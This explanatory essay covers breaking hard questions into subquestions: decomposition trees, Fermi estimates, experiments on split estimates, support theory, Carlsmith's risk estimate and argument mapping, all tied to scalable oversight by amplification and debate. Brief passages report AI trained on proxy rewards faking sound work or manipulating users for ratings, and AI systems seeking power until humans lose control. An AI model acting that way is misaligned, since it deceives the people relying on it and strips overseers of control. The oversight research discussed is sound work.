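# Breaking hard questions into subquestions, and using debate to check the result

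## What it means to break a question into subquestions

Decomposition means answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, answering those, and combining the answers. Philosophers and mathematicians have recommended it for centuries as a way to solve problems. Since 2018, AI researchers have also proposed it as a way to supervise AI systems, reasoning that a person who cannot judge a long piece of AI work as a whole may still be able to judge its parts.

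### A small example

Suppose an AI system reports to a town council that a new bus lane cut car traffic on the main street by 10 per cent. A councillor would find it hard to decide in one step whether to believe this, but some smaller questions are easier to answer. Did the town measure traffic in the same way before and after the lane opened? Did anything else change in the meantime that could explain the fall? Is the 10 per cent figure correctly calculated from the counts? Each of these is a subquestion, a smaller question whose answer helps to settle a larger one.

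A subquestion may itself need splitting. Whether the town measured in the same way depends, among other things, on where the counters stood and when they ran. If the councillor writes each question above the ones it depends on, the result is a decomposition tree:

- Did the bus lane cut car traffic by 10 per cent?
  - Did the town measure traffic in the same way before and after?
    - Did the counters stand in the same places?
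    - Did they run on the same days of the week and in the same season?
  - Did anything else change that could explain the fall?
    - Did a nearby road open or close?
    - Did traffic fall across the whole town?
  - Does the figure follow from the counts?

The questions at the bottom are called leaves. A leaf is small enough for someone to answer or judge directly, so whether a question is a leaf depends on who is judging. A traffic engineer could probably tell at a glance whether two sets of counts are comparable, while the councillor has to break that question into smaller ones.

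The tree also needs a combining rule (technical papers say "aggregator"), which turns the answers to the subquestions into an answer to the question above them. In this example, the rule is to accept the 10 per cent figure only if the counts are comparable, nothing else explains the fall, and the arithmetic is right. Other questions need different rules. To multiply 23 by 14, one can work out 23 × 10 and 23 × 4 separately, and the combining rule is to add the results.

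Some questions can't be broken down with a formula. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives a larger tree for choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The top-level subquestions are how useful the designs are, what they cost, and what risks they carry. The question of cost splits into construction, maintenance, non-financial costs such as disruption, and the trade-off between paying now and paying later. Construction splits further into finding comparable projects, estimating their costs, and working out how this project differs. The tree shows where a value judgement is needed, but somebody still has to decide how much disruption a better service is worth.

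A tree's width, q, is the number of subquestions at each split, and its depth, d, is the number of levels of splitting. A full tree, in which every question above the bottom splits into q parts and every branch has d levels of splitting, has q^d leaves. With a width of three, one level of splitting gives 3 leaves, two levels give 9, and ten levels give 59,049. At a quarter of an hour per leaf, the ten-level tree would take nearly 15,000 hours, but a path from the top question to any single leaf passes through only ten splits. Real trees are usually uneven. In the bus-lane tree, for example, the arithmetic question is already a leaf after one split.

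### Finding an answer and checking one

The councillor uses the tree to check an answer that somebody else has offered. An engineer who had to find the answer would build a different tree. The top question would be open (by how much did the lane change car traffic?), and the subquestions would call for quantities: how many cars a day used the street before the lane, how many used it afterwards, and how many would have used it afterwards without the lane. Suppose the first two answers are 20,000 and 18,000. If traffic elsewhere in the town fell by 4 per cent over the same months, a fair guess for the third is 19,200. The combining rule is now a calculation, which gives a fall of 1,200 from 19,200, or about 6 per cent.

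The councillor does not need to get that far, because learning that traffic fell everywhere is enough to reject the report's reasoning. A failed check like this shows that a figure is poorly supported, but it doesn't give the right figure, and the original could still be correct by luck.

Ought (2019), a non-profit research organisation that ran decomposition experiments with paid participants, came to treat the two uses as separate research programmes. In a progress update, it announced a switch from "factored generation", in which participants broke down a task to do it, to "factored evaluation", in which they broke down the job of evaluating an expert's work.

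Checking an answer can take less work than finding it, because whoever offers the answer has already done the searching. In a puzzle from the mathematician George Pólya's *Mathematical Discovery*, a captain's number of children, his age and the length of his boat in feet multiply to 32,118. He has both sons and daughters, has more years than children, and is under 100. To find the three numbers, one breaks 32,118 into its prime factors (2, 3, 53 and 101), lists the six ways of grouping them into three numbers larger than 1, and rules out the five groupings that break the other conditions. A reader who is given the answer, 6 children, 53 years and 101 feet, only has to multiply the three numbers and check a few conditions.

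In computer science, the class P contains, roughly, the problems whose answers a computer can find quickly, and NP contains those whose answers it can check quickly once it is given them and any supporting evidence. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the two classes as an analogy for supervising AI. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others that they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip.

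However, checking an answer can also take a lot of work. If the claim in the captain puzzle were that 6, 53 and 101 are the *only* solution, the checker would have to go through the other five groupings as well. Claims that an answer is unique, complete or the best available often require this kind of work, because they are claims about all the alternatives. Irving and colleagues give the example of asking where to go on vacation. Someone who sees only the answer "Alaska" has no obvious way to tell whether a better destination exists. They make the same point about a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go far above human level. To judge the move on its own, a person would have to be roughly as strong as the program. An answer may also contain a flaw too subtle for the checker to notice.

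The bus-lane tree has a problem of this kind too. "Did anything else change?" covers every possible cause other than the lane, though it sounds like a small question. The two subquestions beneath it deal with only some of those causes, and the councillor can add only the others that come to mind. If the town has thrown away its original counts, even the question about measurement may be impossible to check, since nobody can count last year's cars now.

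### The oversight problem

AI systems now write programs, proofs and research reports that the people responsible for them lack the time or knowledge to check in full. This lets mistakes through, and it also causes a problem in training. In much of training, a judge (a person, or a weaker model standing in for one) scores the system's outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the system to produce more of what scored well. This is harmless when the judge can tell good work from bad. But when the judge cannot tell a sound traffic study from one that merely looks sound, both get the same reward, and the one that merely looks sound usually takes less work to produce.

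Christiano and colleagues describe the problem as a shortage of training signals. A training signal can come from a computer, as when it scores a game of Go, or from a person, as when someone labels a photograph. Neither source works for making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, tasks they call "beyond human scale". Waiting for results would settle some of these questions, but they say new data on a transit system take ten years to arrive. Developers often train instead on something easier to measure that tends to go along with what they want. They might, for instance, use users' reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system under strong pressure to raise that number may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

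Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a judge supervise AI work the judge could not check unaided. *AGISF Week 4* (2023), a summary of a session from an AI safety course in Paris, reports an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which non-experts supervised a chatbot-style model on multiple-choice questions. The non-experts did fairly well overall but were highly confident in some false answers, which is a concern for any method that relies on judges to know when a question is beyond their ability.

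CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, argues that decomposition helps because small tasks are generally easier to verify than large ones, which makes it easier for people to give a useful training signal on them. The judge must also be able to see that the subquestions cover the whole question and that the rule for combining their answers is right. *AGISF Week 4* expresses doubt that every task can be done by splitting it up, but still considers splitting useful for verifying the output of systems at about human level. This is an opinion with no experiment behind it, but it fits the captain puzzle, since an answer that can't be found piece by piece may still be possible to check that way.

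### Where the idea comes from

René Descartes published four rules of method in 1637, and the second is to divide each difficulty into as many parts as possible and as the solution may require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Method* (2020) pairs this rule with an example from his unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, in which he looks for the shape of lens that brings parallel rays of light to a single point. The answer depends on how the angle at which light strikes a surface relates to the angle at which it bends. That relation depends on how passing from one medium to another bends light, which depends on how light gets through a transparent body. That in turn depends on what the action of light is, which depends on what a natural power is. Descartes proposed to settle the last question first and work back to the lens. Each question here has only one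 subquestion, so the tree is a chain with a width of one and a depth of five, and at least two of its links require experiments.

His fourth rule, to make the enumeration so complete that nothing is left out, matters just as much for checking. In the bus-lane tree, every leaf could get a favourable answer even though drivers had moved to the next street over. The question of whether anything *else* changed would miss this, because the move would be an effect of the lane. A councillor who cared about traffic in the whole town would then be misled by a tree with no visible fault.

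Leibniz objected that Descartes's rule about dividing a problem is of little use unless the art of dividing is explained. He added that an inexperienced person who picks unsuitable parts may make the problem harder. Pólya prints the passage directly under Descartes's rule.

Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) partly explains how to break up a problem. Its list of questions for problem solvers includes "Could you solve a part of the problem?", and it leaves checking the result and the argument to a separate stage at the end. In the entry on decomposing and recombining, Pólya advises the reader to understand the problem as a whole first, then take it apart gradually and no further than necessary, because too many details burden the mind and may hide the main point. For him, recombining often means putting the pieces together into a new and easier problem, which is looser than applying a fixed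 rule to a set of answers.

He also describes checking a proof by parts. If a theorem's hypothesis has three clauses, all of them essential, the reader asks where the proof uses each one. A proof that leaves one out must be wrong, and the reader can establish this without following every line. The test is good at catching omissions, but a proof that uses all three clauses can still contain other errors.

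Descartes and Pólya were advising a single thinker, whereas Ought's factored cognition project divided the parts of a question among many people. *Factored Cognition* defines the term as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. In the design that Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought presented in a 2018 talk, each question gets its own workspace, where one person works on it for a short time, perhaps fifteen minutes. That person can answer the question or pass subquestions to other people, dividing a limited budget of work among them. People can pass only the text of questions and answers between workspaces, plus pointers to documents too long to pass along whole.

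This isolation was meant to ensure that the only information in the system was what people had written down. An observer could then inspect every step, and any bad outcome would have to come about through a series of steps that people endorsed. Stuhlmüller called that a better starting point than training on results alone, though far from a guarantee of good behaviour. However, shortly before setting out his rules in *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes remarks that works by several people are often less perfect than those by one master, and compares old cities that grew piecemeal with towns that a single engineer laid out. Ought hoped to learn from its experiments whether enough small contributions can add up to the answer to any hard question, a claim known as the factored cognition hypothesis.

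Two proposals from 2018 turned the same idea into methods of oversight. Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and the combined answers are used to train a better assistant. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer before a human judge. Their exchange follows a single path down the tree of possible arguments, which is short enough for the judge to read even when the whole tree is too large.

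## Splitting a question and putting the answers back together

Amplification and debate both depend on splitting the question well. How to split it depends mainly on the kind of answer it needs, because each way of splitting has its own rule for combining the answers.

### Ways to split

Many quantities break into factors. A company's sales equal the size of its market times its share of that market, so a forecaster can estimate the two parts and multiply them. Quantities also break into cases that together cover everything. The same company's sales equal the sum of its sales in each region, so the forecaster can estimate sales for each region and add them.

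Splitting a question into cases also works for probabilities, but the combined answer is an average of the answers for each case, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert wants to know the chance of making a profit. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and the chance of a profit is 20 per cent in the rain and 80 per cent in dry weather, the overall chance of a profit is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 62 per cent.

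Other questions break into necessary conditions, all of which must hold, as in the bus-lane tree. To get a probability one multiplies, but the figure for each condition has to assume that the earlier ones hold:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Events that happen in stages often work the same way. A football team's chance of winning a knockout cup is its chance of winning the first match, times its chance of winning the second if it gets there, and so on to the final. If the question is how long a project will take, the answer is instead the sum of the stages' durations.

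Broad questions, like the choice between two transit designs, may have no exact rule for combining the answers to their subquestions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a process that combines scenario planning with probability forecasts on specific questions. The process is based on techniques from the US intelligence community.

A good split leaves nothing out, has little overlap between its parts, makes each part easier than the whole, and comes with a known rule for combining the answers. You can test for gaps by supposing that every subquestion gets a favourable answer and asking whether the main claim could still be false. Overlap causes double counting. For example, adding the commuters who drive to the commuters who take the train counts twice anyone who does both. With necessary conditions, overlap counts the same doubt twice. If "the counters worked"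 and "the counts are reliable" are nearly the same question, and each has a probability of 80 per cent, multiplying them gives 64 per cent when the right figure is close to 80. The formula above avoids this because the second condition is almost certain once the first holds.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) followed similar working rules when they split questions for an experiment in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. They used as many relevant parts as people could handle in the time available, made the parts roughly equal in importance, chose parts that people knew something about, and made sure simple arithmetic would give the final answer. They also relied heavily on percentages, which limit how far wrong a guess can go.

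### A rough estimate and its margin of error

A Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is a rough calculation of an unfamiliar quantity from several more familiar ones. Suppose the councillor wants to know how many hours a year people in a town of 100,000 spend waiting for buses. Hardly anyone could guess that number directly. But perhaps one resident in ten takes a bus on a given day, each rider boards twice, and the average wait is six minutes. That makes 10,000 riders, 20,000 waits and 120,000 minutes, or 2,000 hours a day. Over 300 days, to allow for quiet weekends, the total is 600,000 hours a year.

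Suppose each of the three guesses (the share of residents, the boardings per rider and the wait) is good to within a factor of 2, so the true average wait probably lies between 3 and 12 minutes. Multiplying the guesses adds their errors on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, the squares of their spreads add, so three equal spreads combine into one √3, or about 1.73, times as wide. The product is then good to within a factor of 2^√3, about 3.3, which puts the answer between roughly 180,000 and 2 million hours. If all three guesses are off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which widens the range to between 75,000 and 4.8 million hours.

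If you multiply n estimates, each accurate to within a factor of f, the product is accurate to within a factor of f^√n when the errors are independent and f^n when they are perfectly correlated. For partly correlated errors, with correlation r between each pair, the exponent is √(n + n(n − 1)r). With three estimates and a correlation of 0.5, a factor of 2 error in each becomes a factor of about 5.5 in the product.

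It is easy to make the same error in several estimates. A councillor who thinks the town likes buses will probably overestimate both the number of riders and how often they board. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, warn that such errors can be "explosive". Multiplying two estimates that are each 20 per cent too high gives a result that is 44 per cent too high.

The same arithmetic shows when a split should beat a direct guess. If the councillor could guess the total waiting time to within a factor of 10, multiplying three estimates does better if each is within a factor of about 3.8 and their errors are independent. If the errors all go in the same direction, each estimate has to be within a factor of about 2.2. With six estimates, the limits fall to about 2.6 for independent errors and 1.5 for errors in the same direction. Splitting further is therefore worthwhile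 only if the parts become much easier to estimate. If a direct guess is already within a factor of 2, three independent estimates would each have to be within a factor of 1.5 to improve on it.

Adding estimates compounds their errors less than multiplying them does. If every regional sales figure is right to within a factor of 2, so is the total, no matter which figures are too high or too low. The main danger in adding is leaving out a region. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for the random error of a combined probability estimate, based on features of its parts.

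A second split can check the first. The councillor might start from the buses. If 40 are in service and each picks up 400 passengers a day, there are 16,000 waits a day, and at six minutes each they total 480,000 hours a year. The two results agree fairly well, but both use the same six-minute wait, so their agreement is no evidence that six minutes is right. In 1991, MacGregor and Lichtenstein gave people two estimates of the same quantity from different methods, and MacGregor and Armstrong report that people mostly settled on something between the two.

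### Experiments on human estimates

Armstrong and colleagues gave 151 students at the Wharton business school up to five questions about quantities they were unlikely to know. About half the students guessed directly, while the others answered subquestions from which the researchers calculated the result. One question was how many rolls of Polaroid colour film were used in the United States in 1970. Students given the subquestions estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroids, the rolls used per owner and the share of film that was colour.

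The researchers measured error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both have a ratio of 5. They gave the questions to three groups of students, which produced 13 comparisons between direct guesses and split estimates. The split estimates were significantly better in nine comparisons and worse in only one (6.0 against 5.9, on the number of high-school dropouts). The largest gains came on the hardest questions. In one group, the median direct guess of US tobacco production was off by a factor of 103, while the median split estimate was off by a factor of 2.1. Across all groups, 64 per cent of direct guesses about tobacco were off by a factor of ten or more, but only 20 per cent of split estimates were.

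Splitting a question did not always produce a good answer. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high-school students had sent in for a radio contest. In one group, the median direct guess was off by a factor of 831, and the median split estimate by a factor of 148. The researchers wrote the splits themselves. In a small side test, 11 students who wrote their own splits did worse than 11 who were given one, although the difference was not significant.

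MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar study in 1988, with 16 questions such as the value of cars imported into the United States. MacGregor and Armstrong later sorted some of those questions by the size of the answer and how much people disagreed about it. On six questions where the answer had more than seven digits and guesses varied widely, direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 99 and split estimates by a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and closer agreement, such as the number of physicians, direct estimates did better. They were typically off by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2.3 for split estimates.

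They then tested the pattern on ten new questions. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon, assigned them at random to guess directly or use a split, and collected 1,078 estimates. The table shows the average error ratio (a geometric mean) for each.

| Question (US unless stated) | True value | Direct guess | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
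| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1933 or a similar year of crisis | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
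| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

MacGregor and Armstrong give the year of the bank failures as 1993, which looks like a misprint for 1933, when thousands of American banks failed. Splitting did better on five of the six questions with large answers, though only three of the gains (area, car accidents and wheat) were statistically significant. It did worse on three of the four questions with small answers, and only the loss on Argentine immigrants was significant.

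That question shows how splitting can make an estimate worse. One of its parts was the population of the United States, which people misjudged by a factor of about 2. People's estimates of the parts also varied as much as their direct guesses at the answer, so multiplying the estimates increased the spread. In practice one would look up the population, but other splits can also replace a modest number that people could have guessed with large ones that they can't.

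*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) reported the least favourable result for splitting. Participants gave a range of values for each of several almanac quantities, including a middle estimate and extremes that the truth should rarely fall outside. Some estimated each quantity directly, some used a split written by the experimenters, and some wrote their own. Splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of the middle estimates or on how well the ranges matched reality, and it made no difference who had written the split. Direct estimates tended to be too low and split estimates too high.

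MacGregor and Armstrong's figures show the same reversal. The middle half of direct guesses about men's trousers ran from 1 million to 100 million pairs, all below the true 124 million. The middle half of split estimates ran from about 117 million to 3.4 billion. We would expect this if people avoid very large totals but guess somewhat high on several of the parts. The reversal also helps explain why the experiments' results differ. Splitting pushes estimates upward, so it is likely to help when direct guesses are a hundred times too low and will probably overshoot when they are nearly right.

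Splitting also does little to make people realistic about their accuracy. In the 1994 experiment, people who guessed directly expected 39 per cent of their answers to be within 10 per cent of the truth, but only 11 per cent were. When the question was split, the figures were 33 and 9 per cent. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports a similar problem when advanced programming students estimated how long projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1 per cent tails of the students' ranges. Splitting the projects into subtasks did not change this, but prompting the students for generous upper and lower limits helped.

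For probabilities, splitting into cases gives somewhat better results. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* compared direct answers to 32 general knowledge questions with answers that business students built up from a related event, as in the concert example. The built-up answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. Errors partly cancel in a weighted average, more so than in a chain of multiplied conditions.

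Few of these experiments concern forecasts of whether an event will happen. The forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* makes this point and quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which found surprisingly little research on decomposition in the preceding 25 years. The review does cite studies in which forecasters extended a series of past figures more accurately by estimating its trend, seasonal swings and special events separately. But it warns that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra judgements tire people. A commenter on the post adds that splitting a question makes people think about it longer, so some of the gains in experiments may come from the extra effort.

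Even a rough split can expose a wrong number. The original article by Armstrong and colleagues misprinted the number of postcards in the radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and MacGregor and Armstrong say that later papers repeated the wrong figure without question. If the Philadelphia area had about 300,000 high-school students, 66.5 billion would mean more than 200,000 handwritten cards from each student. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to write such splits to evaluate an answer they had been given. The trainees learned to write complete and useful splits, but wrong facts in a split could seriously bias the result.

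### Long chains and missing branches

Suppose an answer depends on twenty steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance overall, each step would need to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

The figure of 36 per cent depends on the errors being independent. If the steps all fail together, for instance because they rely on the same faulty instrument, the chance that every step is right stays at 95 per cent. If no two errors ever occur together, it falls to zero, because the twenty 5 per cent chances of error add up to 100 per cent. The individual figures alone can't narrow this range, so anyone combining them needs to know something about how the errors are related.

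The checker's mistakes build up in the same way. A judge who wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound steps would find fault with a flawless twenty-step answer about 64 per cent of the time, again assuming independence. Requiring two objections before rejecting an answer would reduce false alarms but also let through answers with a single fatal error. How much damage one wrong step can do depends on the combining rule, and debate researchers have since tried to measure this effect formally.

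All of this assumes that the tree includes every step or case that matters, and people are bad at noticing when it doesn't. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 study). They used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, to list reasons a car might fail to start. The reasons were grouped under headings such as the battery and the fuel system, with a final branch for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

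*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people who saw the full tree put 7.8 per cent of failures under "other". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The failures in those branches now belonged under "other", which should have risen to 46.8 per cent but rose only to 14. People assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 22.7 per cent under "other" when the figure should have been 61.1.

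Expertise helped only a little. Mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience put 6 per cent under "other" with the full tree and 21.5 per cent with a shortened one. The second figure should have been 44.1 per cent. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. An "other" branch therefore does little to protect against omissions, even when the reader knows the subject.

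Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause of failure to be more important when the tree split it into two branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such effects by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their model, each description A has some support, s(A), and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Listing the possibilities a description covers, or "unpacking" it, usually increases its support. The list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make familiar ones more salient.

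Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995) by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others got a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 per cent, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one.

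In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living for one to ten years, or living for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, which add up to 164 rather than 100. Each doctor had compared one specific outcome with an unspecified "anything else", and gave the specific one too much weight. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive or die in hospital, their average estimates added up to 99 per cent, close to the 100 that the formula for support predicts when there are two possibilities.

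The psychologist Edward Wisniewski and his co-authors found that unpacking an event into atypical examples lowered its judged probability, which goes against support theory. They suggest that people understand a broad description in terms of its typical examples. So a list of strange ways for a plan to fail might make failure seem less likely, even though nothing on the list is false.

These effects matter most when one party draws the tree and another judges it. An adviser can sway the judge without saying anything false by naming every way a rival plan could fail and giving their own plan a single branch called "other risks". Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. That would help here too, if the judge can think of what belongs in the broad category.

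### Carlsmith's estimate and the multiple-stage fallacy

A well-known use of necessary conditions is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith split the question into six premises about highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

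| Premise, in brief | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product | Outcomes that end here |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
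| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product is about 5 per cent. The last column splits the chain into exhaustive cases, which makes it easier to see where the other 95 per cent goes. About two-thirds of the total probability falls in cases where the chain fails at one of two premises: that such systems become feasible by 2070, or that safe ones are much harder to build. A reader who now treats the first premise as certain gets only about 8 per cent if the other numbers stay the same.

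However, small changes to the premises' probabilities can change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to about 2. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise like the third should get 40 per cent or 50. In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote in a note added to the report that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

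Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already argued that chains of this kind tend to give answers that are too low, and called this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His best-known example is the journalist Nate Silver's early analysis of Donald Trump's chances in the 2016 Republican primaries. Silver listed six stages. With a 50 per cent chance at each, Trump had about a 2 per cent chance of winning the nomination, but he won it. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the same objection in a review of Carlsmith's report.

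Yudkowsky gives three reasons. People may not fully update on the assumption that the earlier stages happened. They tend to avoid probabilities close to 100 per cent, even when a stage is that likely. And the list of stages may leave out other routes to the same result.

Failing to update can have a large effect. Suppose a candidate faces five contests and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance of winning each, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance of winning each. Before the first contest, the candidate has a 50 per cent chance of winning any given one, and multiplying those five chances together gives about 3 per cent. But a candidate who wins the first contest is probably strong, so the chance of winning the second is 82 per cent, and the chance keeps rising with each further win. The correct chance of winning all five is about 30 per cent.

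One reply is that the multiplication itself causes none of these errors. If the premises are necessary and the probabilities are conditional, the product is correct. Carlsmith stated his probabilities conditionally, and he gave one premise 95 per cent, so he did not avoid high numbers. Direct guesses can also be too high. Psychologists found in the 1970s that people tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, which is one reason plans with many steps often run late. So when the product is lower than a direct guess, it may still be the better estimate.

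The objection about other routes is harder to answer in this way, because it concerns what the tree leaves out. Carlsmith's six premises are meant to describe only one kind of catastrophe, so a reader who takes their product as the total risk from AI will get a figure that is too low. A sensible precaution is to split the same question a second time, by listing the ways the event could happen. If support theory is right, this list will usually raise the estimate, so comparing the two results should at least show how much the estimate depends on the choice of tree.

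*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* cites Yudkowsky and the writer Gwern for the claim that multiplying conditions reliably gives answers that are too low, but treats their arguments as conceptual. It suggests testing the claim with a small experiment. Each question would be randomly assigned to either a split or an ordinary forecast, and four forecasters taking twenty minutes per question could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. Allowing the same time for both kinds of forecast would help separate the effect of splitting from the effect of thinking longer.

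## Laying out an argument so that each step can be checked

Replacing the questions in a decomposition tree with claims turns it into an argument. In the report on the bus lane, the question of whether the town measured traffic in the same way becomes the claim that it did, with the evidence underneath. Each claim sits above the claims that support it, so a reader who doubts one can look below it for the reasons.

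The step from supporting claims to the claim they support is itself a claim, and it can be false even when all the supporting claims are true. Suppose the town's counters stayed in the same places, nothing else in the town changed, and the arithmetic is right. If traffic on the main street often varies by 10 per cent from one month to the next, the fall could still be due to chance. In ordinary prose this step is often just the word "so", which gives a critic little to examine. Methods for laying out arguments differ mainly in how much they require the author to write in place of that word.

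### Diagrams of evidence and argument

In 1913 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a way of charting all the evidence in a trial. The lawyer numbers every fact, gives it a symbol for its type, and draws lines from each piece of evidence to whatever it supports. Evidence that explains a fact away goes on one side of it and evidence that backs it up goes on the other. A witness's statement and the event it describes get separate symbols. If a neighbour says that the accused left the house at midnight, doubts about her eyesight or honesty belong on the line between her statement and his departure. Further marks show how convincing the lawyer finds each step, but these record only one person's judgement.

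In the model that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958, an argument has a claim, the data it starts from, and a warrant, which is a general rule for getting from the data to the claim. A rebuttal lists the exceptions to that rule. For the bus lane, the data are the traffic counts before and after it opened, and the claim is that the lane cut traffic by 10 per cent. The warrant is that when traffic on a street falls just after a new lane opens, the lane caused the fall. The rebuttal is "unless traffic fell across the whole town". Once someone has written the warrant down, a critic can attack it without disputing the counts.

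Modern argument maps are tree diagrams, usually made with software. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a version taught to students, in which each claim has its own box. A green bracket marked "because" holds a reason, and a red one marked "however" holds an objection. Claims share a bracket if they support the conclusion only when taken together, and get separate brackets if they support it independently. Refuting one claim in a shared bracket therefore defeats that whole reason but does not affect the reasons in other brackets. Boxes with dashed borders hold premises that the original text left unstated, so a warrant can appear on the map as a premise.

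Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that if every inference needs an extra premise that the conclusion follows, then the inference from the enlarged set of premises needs one too, and so on without end. The reader eventually has to accept some steps as they stand, so a good layout makes those steps small enough to accept.

### Does mapping arguments make people better at judging them?

Cullen and colleagues tested a 12-week seminar at Princeton in which first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took it, in classes of 15. For the comparison group, the researchers recruited 56 other first-years, mainly students who had wanted a place in the seminar but didn't get one. The study was a quasi-experiment because the university's enrolment rules prevented random assignment.

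Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the comparison group 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was about 0.7 standard deviations (d = 0.71, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar students had started with somewhat lower scores, which left them more room to improve. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which was still statistically significant.

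They also compared essays on the same topics by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a lecture course. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay scored the seminar students higher for structure, accuracy and understanding (d = 0.87, with a wide interval of 0.26 to 1.48).

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the maps. The seminar students spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and got detailed individual feedback, while the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. A course that taught the same skills in prose might have worked as well. To find out, Cullen and colleagues had begun laboratory experiments that gave one group diagrams and another group matching verbal descriptions. They report that some earlier studies found similar effects, but many of those had no comparison group, and most used a different critical thinking test that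 has known flaws. In recent studies that used both tests, the effects were about a third as large on the LSAT questions as on the other test.

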